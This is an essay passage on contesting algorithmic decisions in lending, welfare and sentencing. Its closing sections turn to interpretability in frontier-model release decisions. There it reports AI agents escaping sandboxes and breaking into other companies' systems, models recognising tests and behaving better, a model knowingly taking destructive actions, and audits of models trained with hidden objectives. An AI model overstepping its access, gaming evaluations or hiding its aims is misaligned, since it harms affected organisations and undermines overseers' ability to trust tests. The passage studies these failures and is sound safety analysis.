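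Freiesleben and colleagues also found such conflicts in models trained on German credit data. One model refused an applicant who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have approved the same applicant for 1,382. That is hard to defend, and an auditor would be right to distrust the model. It classified only 68% of test cases correctly. Approving everyone would have been correct slightly more often, since 70% of the people in the data were good risks. But the conflict doesn't show that this applicant was a good risk.

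### Equally accurate models that disagree

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that three other kinds of evidence can justify a reversal. One is predictive multiplicity, the existence of equally accurate models that give the same person different predictions. Suppose the lender trained five equally accurate models on the same data, varying only choices it had no strong reason to make either way, such as the random starting point. Their estimates of our applicant's chance of repaying are 0.56, 0.58, 0.62, 0.63 and 0.64. The lender would have approved her using any of the last three, but it happened to use the one that gave 0.56.

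Her true record supports either approval or refusal. If it supports approval, two of the five models are wrong about her, and if it supports refusal, three are. At least two-fifths are wrong in either case. In general,

P(d̂ ≠ d) ≥ min{P(d̂ = 1), P(d̂ = 0)}

where the probabilities range over the models that the lender's training process could have produced. The result assumes that her data are accurate. To estimate the right-hand side, the lender has to draw its models at random from that process, and a small sample tends to give too low a figure.

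The applicant can show that the lender's evidence does not favour refusing her, unless the lender has a good reason to prefer the model it used. The theorem does not establish a 40% chance that the refusal was wrong. If only 56 of every 100 people with her record repay, the refusal was right and the three approving models are mistaken. She can't win by majority vote either, because models trained on the same data may share an error.

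Huang and Grote distinguish evidence strong enough to trigger a review from evidence strong enough to overturn a decision. The five estimates easily meet the lower standard. To turn the tie into an approval, she also needs a rule about who gets the benefit of the doubt. There is a good argument for giving it to her here, because lending breaks even at the limit and so approving people near it costs the lender little. With the profit and loss figures used earlier, the lender would lose an average of 100 euros on her loan if the lowest estimate were right and gain an average of 100 if the highest were. If the estimates had ranged from 0.20 to 0.90, the lender should have looked for more information instead.

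In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) tested such a rule on data from RisCanvi, a tool that Catalan prisons use to assess the risk of reoffending. They collected 78 readable models with similar accuracy. On average, two of these models agreed about 91% of people. For roughly 30% of people, at least one model disagreed with the rest, and most of these people were close to the threshold.

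Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the models produces. Compared with the single models their search started from, this policy reduced the share of non-reoffenders labelled as likely to reoffend from 43.0% to 27.8%, but raised the share of reoffenders it missed from 17.0% to 31.1%. They call the policy a built-in appeal because it gives a prisoner the result of a successful objection without requiring him to find the other models himself.

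They defend the policy for punitive decisions, in which overestimating risk harms the person assessed. But a loan refusal is not a punishment, and the lender loses money when borrowers default. The policy also becomes more lenient with each model added, so a lender that adopted it would have to set the number of models in advance.

The main practical objection is that the applicant can't collect this evidence. She has neither the lender's data nor the means to train models on them, and even experts generally can't list every good model. The lender would have to search for evidence against itself, and it could limit what it finds by testing only trivial changes to its model. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend sampling from the whole range of plausible, accurate models, without reference to the person's data. An auditor or regulator should decide what that range includes.

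The models can all be accurate and still disagree. Suppose five models each misjudge 20% of applicants, and no two misjudge the same applicant. Any two of them then disagree on 40% of applicants, which Singh and Castillo prove is the worst case. Their own models agreed far more often because they tended to make the same mistakes. But Singh and Castillo had also required the models to meet fairness conditions and to lower a prisoner's risk score when he made progress, and these requirements may have excluded models that would have disagreed.

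If loan officers make the final decisions, they may correct for the model's arbitrariness or pass it on. A lender could find out which by copying the design of *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in selective college admissions. The experiment randomly assigned each reviewer to see scores from one of two equally accurate models, so any systematic difference in outcomes would come from the choice of model.

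### A wrong figure in the file

Suppose the applicant owes 6,000 euros, not 9,000, and has a letter from her creditor to prove it. With the correct figure, the lender's model estimates 0.65, which is above the limit. Freiesleben and colleagues show that the refusal is then epistemically contestable, provided the model decides correctly when given her true record. The lender could dispute that condition only by questioning the model it relies on.

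This is her strongest case. She can make it alongside the argument from multiplicity, even though that argument casts doubt on the model, by presenting the two as alternatives. If the lender trusts its model, the model supports approving her, and if the lender doesn't trust it, the lender shouldn't have used it to refuse her.

The applicant still has to discover the error. Huang and Grote point out that a counterfactual reveals a wrong figure only if it happens to mention that figure. Our applicant can spot the error because the lender told her that she would have received the loan if she had owed 7,500 euros, and she knows that she owes less than that. If the lender had mentioned a higher income instead, the explanation would have been just as true, but she would have learned nothing about the error. Showing every applicant the figures in her file is an easier and more reliable way to reveal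 such errors.

Freiesleben and colleagues also want people to be able to query the model with other inputs, so that they can tell whether an error mattered. The answer to such a query is still a counterfactual, although they present querying as going beyond standard explanations. For example, an applicant might learn that the estimate would have been 0.65 with a debt of 6,000 euros. Unlike with a standard explanation, the applicant chose the question and can prove that the altered figure is the true one.

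### Evidence the model never saw

Suppose the 9,000-euro figure is correct after all, but the applicant has a permanent employment contract, and the model has no input for job security. Freiesleben and colleagues call the contract overruling evidence if considering it would change the decision that her record supports.

In a hypothetical group of 100 people with her record, 56 repay. Forty have permanent contracts, and 32 of them (80%) repay. Of the other 60, only 24 (40%) repay. The estimate of 0.56 is accurate for the whole group, but her contract puts her in the subgroup that the lender should approve. If the lender refuses all 100, it refuses 56 people who would have repaid. If it took contracts into account, it would approve eight people who default and refuse 24 who would have repaid, making 32 mistakes instead of 56.

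Freiesleben and colleagues present a theorem that ideal models never make more mistaken decisions, in expectation, when they use more evidence. Their proof works for an approval limit of 0.5, where both kinds of mistake count equally, but the result can fail at 0.60. More evidence lowers the expected cost of mistakes, but not always their number. Suppose a lender loses 1,500 euros on each wrongful approval and 1,000 on each wrongful refusal, so it approves only applicants with at least a 60% chance of repaying. If 62 of 100 similar applicants would repay, it approves all of them and makes 38 mistakes. New evidence then divides them into one group of 50 in which 33 would repay and another in which 29 would. The lender now refuses the second group, whose repayment rate is 58%, and makes 17 wrongful approvals and 29 wrongful refusals. Its mistakes rise from 38 to 46, but their total cost falls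 from 57,000 to 54,500 euros.

The lender probably doesn't know these percentages, because it has never recorded who has a permanent contract. The applicant therefore has to persuade a loan officer that the contract matters enough, and the outcome may depend on how well she argues. She will also submit only documents that help her. If applicants with permanent contracts send them in, the figure for those who send nothing falls from 56% to 40%, including for any who couldn't get the document in time. A lender that accepts such evidence should ask all borderline applicants for it.

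Explanations can help people decide what evidence to submit when they contest a decision. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's model rates as at high risk of chronic fatigue. A counterfactual explanation shows him that the rating depends on his diet, presumably because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But he has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron, so the usual pattern doesn't apply to him. Without the counterfactual, he might not have known that his diagnosis was relevant, though it doesn't prove the rating wrong. He needs to know a good deal about nutrition and blood disorders to make the connection, which is one reason Huang and Grote want trained case workers to help people contest decisions.

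### Challenges to the lender's own rules

Suppose again that the lender sets a higher limit for women than for men. If every estimate is accurate and every decision follows that policy, no refusal is epistemically contestable in the sense defined above. Our applicant also can't use the framework to argue that 0.60 is too high, or that a lender should consider how a loan would benefit the borrower. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that people can also contest decisions on ethical grounds, but deliberately leave those grounds aside.

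This restriction matters because it excludes some of the challenges for which explanations are most useful. Huang and Grote argue that a rejected job candidate can demand a reversal if he would have been hired had he been white and otherwise the same. He can do so even if another year of experience would also have got him the job, and even if the employer's software treats the extra year as a smaller change. Given the norm against racial discrimination, the counterfactual gives him grounds to object to his own rejection, not just to a decision about somebody similar.

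An employer explaining a rejection may mention only that the candidate lacked a year of experience, even if a different race or gender would also have changed the decision. Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people put their own questions to the model. They would limit the number, because unlimited questions could let someone reconstruct the model or infer private information about others. But a thorough check for discrimination takes many questions, because it has to cover combinations of characteristics. A candidate might have succeeded as a white man but not as a white woman or a Black man. With three protected characteristics and one alternative for each, there are seven combinations to test, and with ten there are 1,023. Candidates would therefore need help choosing which questions to ask.

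A person may also have reasons to contest a decision she is unlikely to reverse. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) distinguishes contestation's value in correcting errors from its value in respecting a litigant's dignity. The formal framework doesn't measure respect for dignity, because it counts a challenge as successful only if the decision changes.

To challenge the limit of 0.60 itself, the applicant needs to know why the lender chose it. Selbst and Barocas recommend that companies document how they developed a model, including the aims they pursued, the alternatives they rejected and the constraints they worked under. A lender might design its model to minimise defaults, to maximise profit or to reach people whom other lenders overlook, and each aim could lead it to refuse different people. The applicant might learn from the documents which aim the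 lender had and whether it considered another. Under this proposal, however, a company could keep the documents private until others gained access to them, for example through a lawsuit.

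## When the decision-maker is a public authority

A public authority owes people more than a correct outcome, because they cannot choose a different one. A loan applicant who dislikes one lender's methods can try another, but someone claiming unemployment benefit has only one government to claim it from, and a defendant can't move her case to a court that gives lighter sentences. Even if your neighbour correctly works out that you owe 300 dollars in tax, she may not take the money from you. A tax official may, but only if legislation creates the debt, and only after telling you about it and giving you a chance to dispute it.

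Lazar sorts these demands by whether they concern what the powerful do, how they do it or who they are. A good outcome meets only the "what" demands. To meet the "how" demands, officials must stay within limits, follow rules that people can know in advance, treat like cases alike and let people challenge the result. To meet the "who" demands, they must show that they have the right to decide, which in a democracy comes from the citizens.

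### What reasons do in law

Legal systems meet some of these demands by requiring officials to give reasons, though less often than people assume. Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, point out that courts make many decisions without giving detailed reasons, or any at all. Judges rule on objections with a single word, and juries don't explain their verdicts.

In *The Case Against Explainability*, Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) identify four functions of reason-giving in law. It makes officials take more care over decisions, because they will have to defend them. It lets people challenge the reasons for a decision, and it respects both sides as people who can think and argue. It also strengthens the official's authority, because people more readily accept a decision that comes with reasons. The three authors argue that explanations of an AI system's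 output, when given to the people it affects, largely fail at the first three functions but do strengthen authority. They regard that success as a danger, since a persuasive explanation can manipulate people.

The argument about care is right. Knowing that other software will explain a model's output later doesn't make that output any better. The officials who choose the model could still feel pressure to take care, but only if they have to defend its rules themselves. The argument about challenges goes too far, because someone who learns that a debt counted against her can check whether the debt is hers.

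In *Thinking Like a Lawyer*, the legal scholar Frederick Schauer (2009) observes that a reason is nearly always broader than the decision it supports. A doctor who says she prescribed a statin because her patient had high cholesterol implies that she has a reason to prescribe statins to other patients with high cholesterol. A court that gives a reason likewise announces something close to a rule, and commits itself to following it unless a later case differs in some relevant way. Schauer compares giving a reason to making a promise, because other people will rely on it.

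Courts sometimes break the promise to apply their stated reasons to later cases. In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), the US Supreme Court stopped state courts from enforcing agreements that kept houses from buyers of particular races. It reasoned that private discrimination becomes an act of the state when a court enforces it. That reason would also have covered racist wills and racially motivated complaints of trespass, but the Court never applied it to them. Schauer sees such episodes as a sign that a court didn't take its stated reason very seriously. They also show why an official might prefer to say little, since a broad reason helps to decide future cases whose facts she cannot foresee.

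An explanation of a model's output usually lacks this breadth. If a welfare office tells a claimant that her savings lowered her score by nine points, it hasn't said that the same savings will lower the next claimant's score by as much, because the effect may depend on his age or rent, so neither claimant can hold the office to anything. The office gives a reason in Schauer's sense when it states a rule, such as "we count income in the fortnight in which you earn it", which commits it as the 8,000-euro rule committed the loan officer.

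### Why legitimate power needs explaining

Babic and colleagues would replace the right to an explanation with a right to a justification. Lazar rejects this where power is used to govern, because justifying the outcome leaves open the questions of how that power is used and who uses it. He adds that people may need explanations most when a decision has no justification.

The contentious part of Lazar's argument is the publicity requirement, under which those who govern have legitimacy and authority only if citizens can find out whether they do. He imagines a town that uses a secret computer draw to appoint 100 litter constables and keeps no record of the result. One of them orders you to pick up some litter that you didn't drop. She is a constable but can't prove it. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give her authority. A critic could reply that she has authority and lacks only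 the evidence. Even so, you can't tell her from an impostor, so you have no more reason to obey her than to obey an impostor.

Lazar wants officials to be able to say which rules a computer system applies and whether anyone altered those rules to suit the software. They should also be able to say what data the system uses, whether a small change in the data would reverse a result, and who chose the system's aims. Each decision must be traceable to someone whom the citizens authorised. None of this requires a technical account of how a neural network works. If publishing the details would help people to cheat, officials can disclose them privately to elected representatives. Lazar thinks an army should do the same when it uses AI against an enemy.

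Lazar also answers the argument from reliability. He accepts it for drugs, because researchers can test them and doctors generally want their patients to recover. But a judge who detains a defendant because a model predicts he would be arrested if released never learns whether the prediction was right. Lazar thinks accuracy is not enough even where it is beyond doubt. He compares this to the case of a wise and benign dictator, whom citizens still have good reason to overthrow.

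### Dependence on officials and experts

The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk shares Lazar's concern with power but asks which explanations would help citizens. Pamuk argues in *Beyond Transparency: Democratizing Algorithmic Governance* that counterfactual explanations make people dependent on the state and that technical transparency makes them dependent on experts.

Suppose a child protection agency's model rates a child as high risk, and the agency tells the parents that the rating would fall if they moved house. This helps the parents, who now know how to keep their child. But they can't check why moving would help, and with so much at stake they will probably move. This gives the agency power over where they live. A social worker's advice could be just as intrusive, but the parents could question her and argue their case. Pamuk adds that people who comply make the model's predictions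 more accurate, which makes the system harder to reform.

Disclosing more about the model creates a different problem, because most citizens cannot interpret a description of its architecture or a chart of Shapley values. Officials often cannot either, so they rely on specialists, frequently from the company that built the system. Pamuk's example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores children referred to the welfare authorities in a Pennsylvania county. The county published a good deal about the tool's data and methods and invited outside evaluations, but researchers still disagree about its effect on racial bias. Its designers reported that it had reduced the bias, while another group found racial disparities in its predictions and concluded that staff had lessened them by distrusting its advice. The affected families have had no public forum in which to settle the question.

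Pamuk wants officials to justify the system as a whole. They would explain in public why they set it up, what it optimises, which errors they chose to tolerate and who gains or loses from it. Legislators, journalists, protesters and people at public hearings would then judge these explanations by political standards, and could dispute the standards too.

The British government's exam algorithm shows what explaining a system's aims can achieve. In 2020 the pandemic forced the cancellation of A-levels, the exams that decide many university places. The exam regulator instead calculated grades from each school's past results, pupils' rank within their school and their earlier exam results. Almost 40% of pupils got lower grades than they had expected, and good pupils at large state schools suffered most. A counterfactual explanation would have been that such a pupil needed a higher rank. By then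 she could not have acted on it, and it would have hidden the unfairness to schools like hers. But the government had explained that its aims included preventing grade inflation and preserving past averages, so people could trace the pattern of lower grades to particular choices. After protests, the head of the regulator and the education department's most senior civil servant resigned.

Pamuk uses this case to criticise Lazar. She thinks the algorithm would pass his tests because it was properly authorised, followed fixed rules and did not discriminate on any legally protected ground. This is a little unfair to Lazar, who also wants officials to publish the value judgments behind a system so that citizens can object to them. But Pamuk is right that many people objected because the algorithm favoured private schools over state schools, and that no existing legal standard would have settled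 whether this was acceptable.

### Robodebt

The Australian welfare program mentioned earlier, known as Robodebt, is a harder case for Pamuk. From 2015 to 2019, the government compared people's annual incomes in tax office records with the earnings they had reported each fortnight while on benefits. If someone didn't produce old payslips to explain a difference, the system divided the tax office's figure evenly across the fortnights and demanded repayment.

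The woman in the earlier example earned 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the rest, but she would appear to have earned 1,000 every fortnight. Suppose she claimed a benefit for her 13 fortnights without work and that, to simplify, it paid 500 dollars a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above 100.

| | Her real income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight while on benefit | 0 | 1,000 |
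| Entitlement per fortnight | 500 | 500 − 0.5 × 900 = 50 |
| Entitlement over 13 fortnights | 6,500 | 650 |
| Amount she received | 6,500 | 6,500 |
| Debt | 0 | 5,850 |

Anyone who can work out an average can follow this method, but the law based entitlement on what people earned in each fortnight, which an annual average doesn't show. In November 2019, the government conceded this point in a case brought by Deanna Amato, and the Federal Court declared that averaged income could not establish that she owed a debt.

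A class action followed. When approving the settlement in 2021, the court recorded that the government had unlawfully claimed at least 1.76 billion dollars from about 433,000 people, and had collected about 751 million. The government refunded what it had collected, dropped the remaining claims and paid 112 million dollars in compensation, including legal costs. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further 475 million. A royal commission reported in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that debts calculated this way might be inconsistent with the legislation.

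Being able to explain the method therefore did nothing to justify the debts. The explanation was still needed to show that they were unjustified, because someone who receives a demand for 5,850 dollars cannot say what is wrong with it until she learns about the averaging. Lazar uses the case as an example of an explanation revealing that officials were applying a rule they had no right to apply.

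Robodebt also shows why political justification needs legal standards alongside it. Ministers publicly defended the scheme as a way to recover overpayments and save money, and it continued for years until a court case ended it. The people affected were an unpopular minority, and the political process had not protected them. In the exam case, by contrast, the formula broke no law, and the grounds for rejecting it came from the public's political judgment.

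But individual challenges weren't enough either. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled for several recipients because averaging could not prove a debt. The tribunal didn't publish such rulings and the department didn't appeal, so it could cancel those debts and go on averaging everyone else's income. In Schauer's terms, the tribunal had given a reason that covered hundreds of thousands of people, but nobody made the department apply it to the other cases. Pamuk's demand that the whole system be justified would have been useful here, provided that the justification had to address whether the system was lawful.

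### State v. Loomis

Unlike the Robodebt formula, which anyone could have known, the calculation at issue in *State v. Loomis* (2016) was unknown to everyone in the courtroom. The Wisconsin Supreme Court had to decide whether a judge could still use the resulting score. It came from COMPAS, software whose maker, Northpointe, treated the weights as a trade secret. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. A report prepared for his sentencing included COMPAS scores that rated him a high risk, and the judge mentioned them when he sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

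Loomis argued that this denied him due process, and the court rejected each of his arguments:

- He said that he could not test the accuracy of the information used to sentence him. The court answered that the scores came from public records and his own answers, which he could check and dispute.
- He said that a score based on groups could not support a sentence for an individual. The court answered that the judge had considered other factors and would have imposed the same sentence without the score.
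- He objected that COMPAS took account of his sex. The court answered that men and women reoffend at different rates, so including sex made the scores more accurate.

The court did bar judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it required them to give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports that contain the scores must also carry warnings, including that the method is secret, that no study has validated the tool for Wisconsin's population, and that some studies have raised questions about whether it rates too many minority offenders as high-risk.

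Under this reasoning, a court doesn't need an explanation of the tool if the judge can justify the sentence without it. This resembles Buijsman's proposal to explain the final decision and leave the system opaque. The approach works only if the score makes no difference to the sentence. If two defendants have the same record and the one with the higher score gets an extra year, the judge's other reasons cannot account for that year. If the score never has such an effect, the judge doesn't need to see it before sentencing. The court also saw other uses for the score, such as setting the terms of probation, and these avoid the problem.

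The court's answer about accuracy is weaker. Loomis could check whether the file listed his convictions correctly, but not whether COMPAS gave them too much weight. The warnings don't solve this problem, because they advise caution without specifying how far a judge should discount the score. Lazar would also ask who authorised Northpointe. Its managers could affect defendants in dozens of jurisdictions by changing how COMPAS treats fairness, and no voter or legislature gave them that role.

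*Loomis* shows that a US court may consider an explanation of a risk score unnecessary, but the ruling does not settle whether the defendant had a fair chance to answer everything that counted against him.

### Could a model be easier to review than an official?

Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that AI could eventually make it easier for courts to find out why a public authority made a decision. When an examiner refuses a disability claim, a court can read her stated reasons but can't look inside her mind to check them. She may not know what influenced her, and experienced officials learn to write reasons that survive review. Researchers can examine the inside of a neural network, however, and future methods might show whether a model relied on a forbidden factor, or whether it actually considered an alternative that a member of the public had proposed.

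Caputo sees this as a way to solve an old problem. Since the 1880s, when Congress created a commission to regulate the railways, US agencies have needed experts whose work judges and legislators struggle to follow. Courts responded by checking procedure and paperwork instead of substance. The paperwork has since become a burden. A recent change to one air pollution limit took three years and involved 700,000 public comments. If courts could verify an agency's reasoning directly, they could require less paperwork.

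He calls this part of his argument speculative, and the many incompatible explanations that fitted the tiny XOR network are a reason for caution. A court would need to know that an agency hadn't chosen its explanation because it made the model look lawful.

Caputo's nearer-term proposals don't depend on such advances. Agencies would keep a dossier on each important AI system, recording its purpose, data, test results, known weaknesses, changes and the officials responsible for it. If a change to the model significantly altered outcomes, the agency would have to announce and explain it as a change to the rule the model applies. Courts would presume that the technical side of a decision was reasonable if the agency had put the system through a proper independent audit, though people could still challenge it by pointing to specific flaws. If a company claimed trade secrecy, a court could show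 the details to the challenger's experts under a confidentiality order, a safeguard Loomis did not have.

Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, are much less hopeful about the systems that British police forces are now adopting. Official guidance is still designed for tools with one defined task, such as matching faces, where a force can count the errors and vary the inputs. A general-purpose language model can summarise witness statements and assess safeguarding referrals, and neither task has a single correct output to score against. A force that uses a commercial model through the vendor's servers has no access to the internals that Caputo's future auditors would examine. The force gets a fluent rationale with every answer, but the rationale may not reflect how the model reached the answer.

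Police forces usually promise that an officer will review the output. Relins and Birks reply that an officer can find the errors in an analysis only by repeating the work, in which case the model has saved no time. That is true of omissions, but not of every error. If a summary of a 200-page file cites a page for each of its 12 claims, an officer can check all 12 quickly, but she has to read the file to find an important fact that the summary left out. A supervisor who later relies on the summary to decide whether a child is in danger may not know that nobody read the full file.

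Relins and Birks recommend using narrow tools where they are sufficient, and pausing the operational use of general-purpose models in policing until researchers have tested them on specific police tasks. Such tests would have to measure omissions as well as mistakes.

The two views conflict less than they appear to, because Caputo describes what reviewers could do with full access and better methods, which a police force buying a commercial service today lacks. Some of this gap comes from how public bodies buy AI. Llama, one of the models Relins and Birks discuss, can be downloaded, so a public body could run it on its own computers and let researchers examine it. Caputo suggests that governments insist on audit rights in their contracts and build their own systems for core functions. A national body could do this, although a small police force can't do it alone.

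Even complete access to a model would reveal nothing about the people who decided to use it. Robodebt's averaging formula, for example, could not have shown that lawyers had warned against it in 2014. The royal commission had to obtain the departments' documents and question officials and former ministers under oath to establish that.

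## Using interpretability findings to decide whether to release a frontier model

A police force that uses a commercial model through the vendor's servers cannot examine the model's internal computations, but the vendor can. Companies that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) can record the numbers a model computes, change some of them and run the model again. They now report such experiments in the documents they publish to defend releasing a model.

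### What the developer has to decide

A developer has to judge more than once whether a model is safe enough for the next step, which may be further training, staff use or public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. OpenAI confines research models to sandboxes (closed-off computing environments), tests and monitors the models its staff use, and adds protections against misuse for released models.

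A model can do harm before it is released. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts how AI agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI in July 2026 escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to turn into a product. The decision to keep a model in-house therefore needs its own justification.

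Whether to release a model depends partly on what it can do, which behavioural tests usually reveal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that the Astra model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them. This finding, which did not require explaining the model's internal workings, put Astra in OpenAI's "Critical" category and triggered stronger safeguards.

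The other part is whether the model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developer did not intend. Behavioural tests are weaker evidence here, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Its written reasoning may not mention that it recognised the test, just as the models in the hint experiments often did not mention the hint. Developers examine the model's internals partly to find out how far they can trust their tests.

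### The main tools

A language model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations, which its layers transform one after another. Many concepts correspond roughly to directions in the space of these lists, so a researcher can look for a concept by measuring how far an activation points in that concept's direction.

A probe does this for a concept chosen in advance. To build one for lying, a researcher collects texts in which the model lies and texts in which it tells the truth, records the activation h at one layer for each, and fits a formula:

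p = σ(w · h + b)

Here w is a list of weights, b is a constant and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. The researcher then applies the formula to new texts, which takes little computation. But if every lie in the collection was about money, the probe may detect mentions of money instead of lies. It may also fail on new subjects. Henry cites a 2021 study of the language model BERT in which a neuron that seemed to encode one simple concept did not show the same pattern on another dataset.

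A sparse autoencoder needs no labelled examples. It is a second, simpler network that learns to rebuild each activation from a small number of parts:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a direction, called a feature, and each f is the strength of that feature, which is zero or positive. Training minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty on the total strength, λ(f₁ + … + fₙ), so most strengths are zero for any given text. Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and name it. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods Anthropic used on its model Claude Mythos Preview, lists features named "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion". These names are people's interpretations. The rebuilding is also imperfect, so a dangerous concept could be in the part of the activation that the features do not reproduce.

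Attribution graphs show how features combine to produce one output. Researchers replace parts of the network with sparse features, run a prompt, and calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer. If a "Texas" feature has a strength of 2 and its connection to "Austin" has a weight of 0.4, it contributes 0.8 to "Austin". They discard the small contributions and draw the rest as a graph. For a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the graph might run from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin". The graph covers one prompt and describes the replacement network, so researchers still have to test it on the original network.

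Steering provides such a test. The researcher adds a direction v to the activations while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength and sign of the push. If the direction stands for "Texas" and subtracting it stops the model from answering "Austin", the model was using that direction. A strong push in any direction can disrupt a model, so careful researchers also test random directions.

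People need training to read the outputs of these tools. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduces a method that describes activations in ordinary sentences. One copy of the model turns an activation into text, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Anthropic trains both to make the rebuilt activation match the original. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026) that this training does not directly reward faithful descriptions. One description mentioned the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which did not appear in the text the model had read. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across many descriptions and checks them by other methods. Producing hundreds of words for each activation also takes too much computation for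 routine monitoring, for which a probe is more practical.

### Alarm, diagnosis and assurance

Developers can use an interpretability finding to raise an alarm, diagnose a known fault, or assure themselves that a fault is absent.

An alarm only has to direct someone's attention, so it can be useful even if most of its flags are false. According to *Section 4b*, which summarizes part of the Mythos Preview system card (the developer's report on the model's tests and risks), Anthropic sampled transcripts during training and flagged them using features for deception, test awareness and cheating on tasks. Suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain cheating, and an alarm flags 80% of those and 5% of the rest. It flags 80 transcripts with cheating and 495 without, so reviewers can find most of the cheating by reading 575 transcripts instead of 10,000.

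Diagnosis starts from behaviour that someone has already observed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and natural language autoencoders helped Anthropic find the training data responsible. A developer can check such a diagnosis by removing the data, retraining the model and seeing whether the fault disappears.

Investigating a serious incident is harder because the incident may be impossible to reproduce. Developers also have to notice an incident before they can use interpretability tools to diagnose it. Anthropic assessed four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It reports finding three of them through an automated search of about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts, and Anthropic found the fourth case only when it gathered material for METR, an organisation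 that evaluates AI models.

Diagnosis also depends on access to the model. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They had about 1,300 transcripts but could not run the main model, and OpenAI told METR that OpenAI's researchers couldn't either. Henry notes that METR's 91-page report never uses the word "interpretability". He argues that the model seemed unreadable because nobody had examined its internals, though he accepts that existing tools work poorly on long episodes like this one.

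Assurance is the hardest of the three uses because a false alarm or a wrong diagnosis gives people something to check, but a clean result doesn't. A model with a clean result may still have a fault that involves a concept nobody built a probe for, or that appears only in circumstances nobody tried. The developer needs to know how often the tool finds a fault when there is one, and can't learn this from models whose faults are unknown. Researchers therefore plant faults in models and test whether auditors find them.

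### Audits of models with planted faults

Anthropic published the best-known experiment of this kind, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, in March 2025. Researchers trained a language model to give the answers it had learned that reward models (programs that score answers during training) favour, even when users would not want those answers. Four teams who didn't know the objective then had three days to investigate. Three teams had the model's training data and its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and all three found the objective using sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the data. The fourth team could only send the model questions, as a customer could, and did not find it.

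The audit showed that auditors can find a hidden objective, and that their access makes a large difference. It provides less evidence about interpretability, because the successful teams had the training data as well as the model's internals. Anthropic later gave a similar task to automated auditors, using a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose hidden motivation made it add chocolate to every recipe and ask for tips. In previous experiments, interpretability tools had helped by leading the auditor back to the training data that caused the odd behaviour. Without that data, auditors with natural language autoencoders identified the motivation 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other tools.

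This is a large improvement for someone who hopes to find a fault, but the auditor still missed the motivation at least 85% of the time, so failing to find a fault is weak evidence that there is none. The auditor had to name the single motive behind dozens of behaviours, which is harder than noticing that something is wrong. But real faults may be harder to find than planted ones. Anthropic calls the game a toy model and interprets the results cautiously.

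### Findings in actual release decisions

The clearest use so far has been to check whether a good test result can be trusted. In 2025 Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 100 scenarios designed to elicit harmful actions. According to Henry's account of the system card, the model took no harmful actions, but its responses expressed suspicion of a test in more than 80% of the scenarios. Researchers then found directions in its activations that seemed to represent this awareness, some as simple as the difference between the activations for "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". When they steered the model away from these directions, it mentioned tests less often. It also took the harmful action in 0% to 5% of cases under most settings, and in up to 8% or 9% with some directions. Steering with random directions neither reduced mentions of tests nor increased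 harmful actions.

The rate of zero was therefore partly a result of the model recognising the test. But even the worst result under steering was no worse than the previous model's rate of about 11%. Anthropic thought that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles, and did not conclude that the model was scheming. The finding made the test score less reassuring, but it did not show that the model was dangerous.

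Later audits looked for test awareness that models did not mention. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code, natural language autoencoders found signs of this awareness 16% of the time, though the model never mentioned it. The figure was 26% on a standard coding benchmark and under 1% in real conversations. The low figure for real conversations suggests that the method does not find test awareness everywhere. Anthropic used the method in its audits of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview before releasing them.

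Claude Mythos 5 was known to sometimes take reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal. In June 2026 Anthropic reported interpretability analyses indicating that the model was aware, while it acted, that these actions were transgressive. This counts against treating them as innocent mistakes, and it suggests that teaching the model which actions are forbidden would not be enough. Anthropic still released the model, after judging its behaviour roughly comparable to that of its recent predecessors.

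The structure of the company's risk reports gives some idea of how much weight such findings carry. In an earlier one, Anthropic argues that its model could not have undermined the assessment of its alignment. "Exploratory" interpretability work is one of at least six supports for this claim, alongside the model's unreliability on complex tasks and tests of its ability to commit sabotage. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, makes eight main claims. The third is that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It has four grounds:

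- experience with earlier models
- experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment
- the particular way Anthropic trained the models
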